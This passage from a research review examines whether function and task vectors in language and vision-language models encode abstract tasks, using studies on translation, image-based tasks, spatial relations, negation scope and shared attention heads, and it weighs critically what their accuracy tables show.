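But a better rank is a weak sign of success. Laiyk and colleagues note that a word's rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement, although the model would still never output it. For "password", a vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" in Llama 3.2 3B by 21 percentage points, but the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations gained half a point or less. The vector seems to combine a general signal for translation with a bias toward certain languages. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise found both general and language-specific features for translation.

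Opiełka and colleagues found a similar mixture. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts. So a function vector can encode the output language as vaguely as "not English".

Vectors for classification also transfer between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from one language can steer the model in several others, even when the prompt contains misleading labels. This is weaker evidence that the vectors represent an abstract task, because a vector that only made the names of emotions more likely would also help.

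### From text examples to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, changed the type of input. They used models that accept both text and images, and six tasks such as naming a country's capital or an animal's young. They took a task vector from five text examples, such as "Greece : Athens", and patched it into a prompt that contained only a picture, for instance a flag. The average accuracies were:

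| Model | Picture alone | Image examples in the prompt | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples | Vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 1% | 43% | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 18% | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | – | 18% | – | 32% |

The vector from text examples worked better on pictures than the text examples themselves, which often led the model to describe the picture instead of doing the task. It also worked better than the vector from image examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give a noisier vector because the model has to recognise what is in the pictures before it can infer the task.

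In Idefics2, vectors from text and image examples also clustered by task rather than by type of input, except that the clusters for a food's colour and its flavour were not well separated. A vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples, and the average of the two worked better than either. Unlike adding two function vectors, averaging doesn't make the intervention stronger, so added strength doesn't explain the improvement, though averaging may just reduce noise.

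Luo and colleagues used the entire hidden state at a middle layer, while Davidson and colleagues used function vectors, which contain the outputs of selected heads. Different heads could write the task into the hidden state and still produce a similar result, so the two findings may be compatible even though they seem to contradict each other.

The type of answer may also explain much of the transfer. Each of the six tasks has its own kind of answer, such as cities, currencies or colours. A vector that encoded "name a city connected with this picture" would often produce the capital. To rule this out, we would need two tasks with the same kind of answer.

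### Spatial relations between objects

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of this kind. Its artificial pictures show one object in the middle, one each above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth elsewhere. The prompt names the middle object, and four demonstrations show which relation the model should use. The answer is always another object, so the type of answer does not reveal whether the relation is "above" or "below".

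Both models they tested were bad at this. With four demonstrations, OpenFlamingo was right 9.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL 26.8%, although naming any of the other five objects at random would score 20%. On pictures of objects that Fu and colleagues had not used to build the vectors, the accuracies were as follows, with the function vectors added to zero-shot prompts:

| Model | Four demonstrations | Extracted function vector | Function vector after training |
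|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

For Qwen3-VL, the vector extracted from demonstrations scored 23.3%, close to guessing at random. Training the vector on correct answers worked much better. The model can therefore use a vector for a spatial relation, but its demonstrations do not seem to produce a good one.

Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors to handle relations they had not built a vector for, such as "above left". They weighted the four original vectors by how well each predicted the answer to a single example. Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% this way, compared with 28.7% with four demonstrations. This suggests that the vectors contain information about direction that the model can recombine.

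OpenFlamingo's vectors probably contain much less information. The cosine similarity between any two of them was at least 0.90, even for "above" and "below". In Qwen3-VL, the similarities ranged from −0.02 to 0.56, with 0.01 for "above" and "below". OpenFlamingo's vectors may mostly encode "name another object in the picture".

This affects how we should interpret another of their results, that OpenFlamingo's vectors from artificial pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors from photographs did. A general instruction to name an object would also transfer. Testing a vector for the wrong relation would show whether the relation itself had transferred, but the comparison did not include one.

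### Negated sentences

If a model represents a task abstractly, its performance should not depend much on how it has to write the answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested this with sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word. The other was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects, in four output formats. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, along with those of a simple rule:

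| Task | Example answer | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | not | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | not call customer service often | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put the scope in brackets | I do not [call customer service often]. | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | often | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, … | 0% | 0% | 55.7% |

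The four scope formats require the same knowledge of the sentence, yet Qwen3-4B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 76% across them. Some of this variation must come from how hard the answer is to write in each format. For example, marking every token requires exact counting.

Yanaka and Yamamoto then injected function vectors and task vectors into zero-shot prompts, and measured accuracy only on sentences that the model had got right with demonstrations. For the negation word, accuracy was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For the scope, it was between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, format and type of vector. They suggest that the models may have trouble recognising a task with several output tokens, or may not infer the concept of scope from the demonstrations.

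The success with the negation word is weak evidence that the vector represents negation, because the simple rule of answering "not" every time scores as well as either model. A vector that only made the model say "not" could therefore do well too.

### Where different prompts lead to the same computation

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some of the same attention heads represent a task whether the prompt uses instructions or demonstrations. They applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and looked for words that describe the task. For antonyms, some heads gave "opposite" and "reverse". For capitals, one head gave "cities" with both kinds of prompt, and it gave "companies" when the task was to name the maker of a product. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these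 lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

The selected heads wrote similar words for both kinds of prompt, which is expected because Yang and colleagues selected them using one list of words per task. Their causal test is more informative. They recorded the heads' average outputs with instructions or with demonstrations and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from both sources had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not work. Patching recovered 10 to 90% of the performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

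They also strengthened the lexical task heads on prompts that the model had got wrong. More of the heads that carry out the next step, retrieving facts about the test input, then produced the right answer. Instructions and demonstrations can therefore reach the same retrieval step through shared heads, even if the function vector heads mostly differ.

A test by Opiełka and colleagues also suggests that head outputs that look very different across formats can have the same effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, they took a head's average output from prompts in one format and inserted it into prompts with uninformative demonstrations in another format. The best head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by 0.23, and the best head's output from French prompts raised it by 0.41. For each combination of formats, between one and four of the top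 five heads were among the usual function vector heads, and none were concept heads. But transfer into multiple-choice prompts barely worked, raising the probability of the correct answer by at most 0.02.

These experiments favour several codes that lead to the same later computation. A single abstract code does not easily explain why instructions and demonstrations involve different heads, or why concept vectors cannot start a task. A code for the answer's type and format explains the opening bracket and perhaps the negation word. It doesn't explain why the lexical heads for antonyms give "opposite", or how Qwen3-VL can use separate vectors for "above" and "below".

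Function vectors may still contain a small abstract part that the format hides. One could test this by subtracting the average vector for each format and patching what remains into a prompt with a different format. The test would use pairs of tasks with the same type of answer, such as naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. If the remainder still made the model do the correct task in each pair, neither format nor answer type could explain the result.
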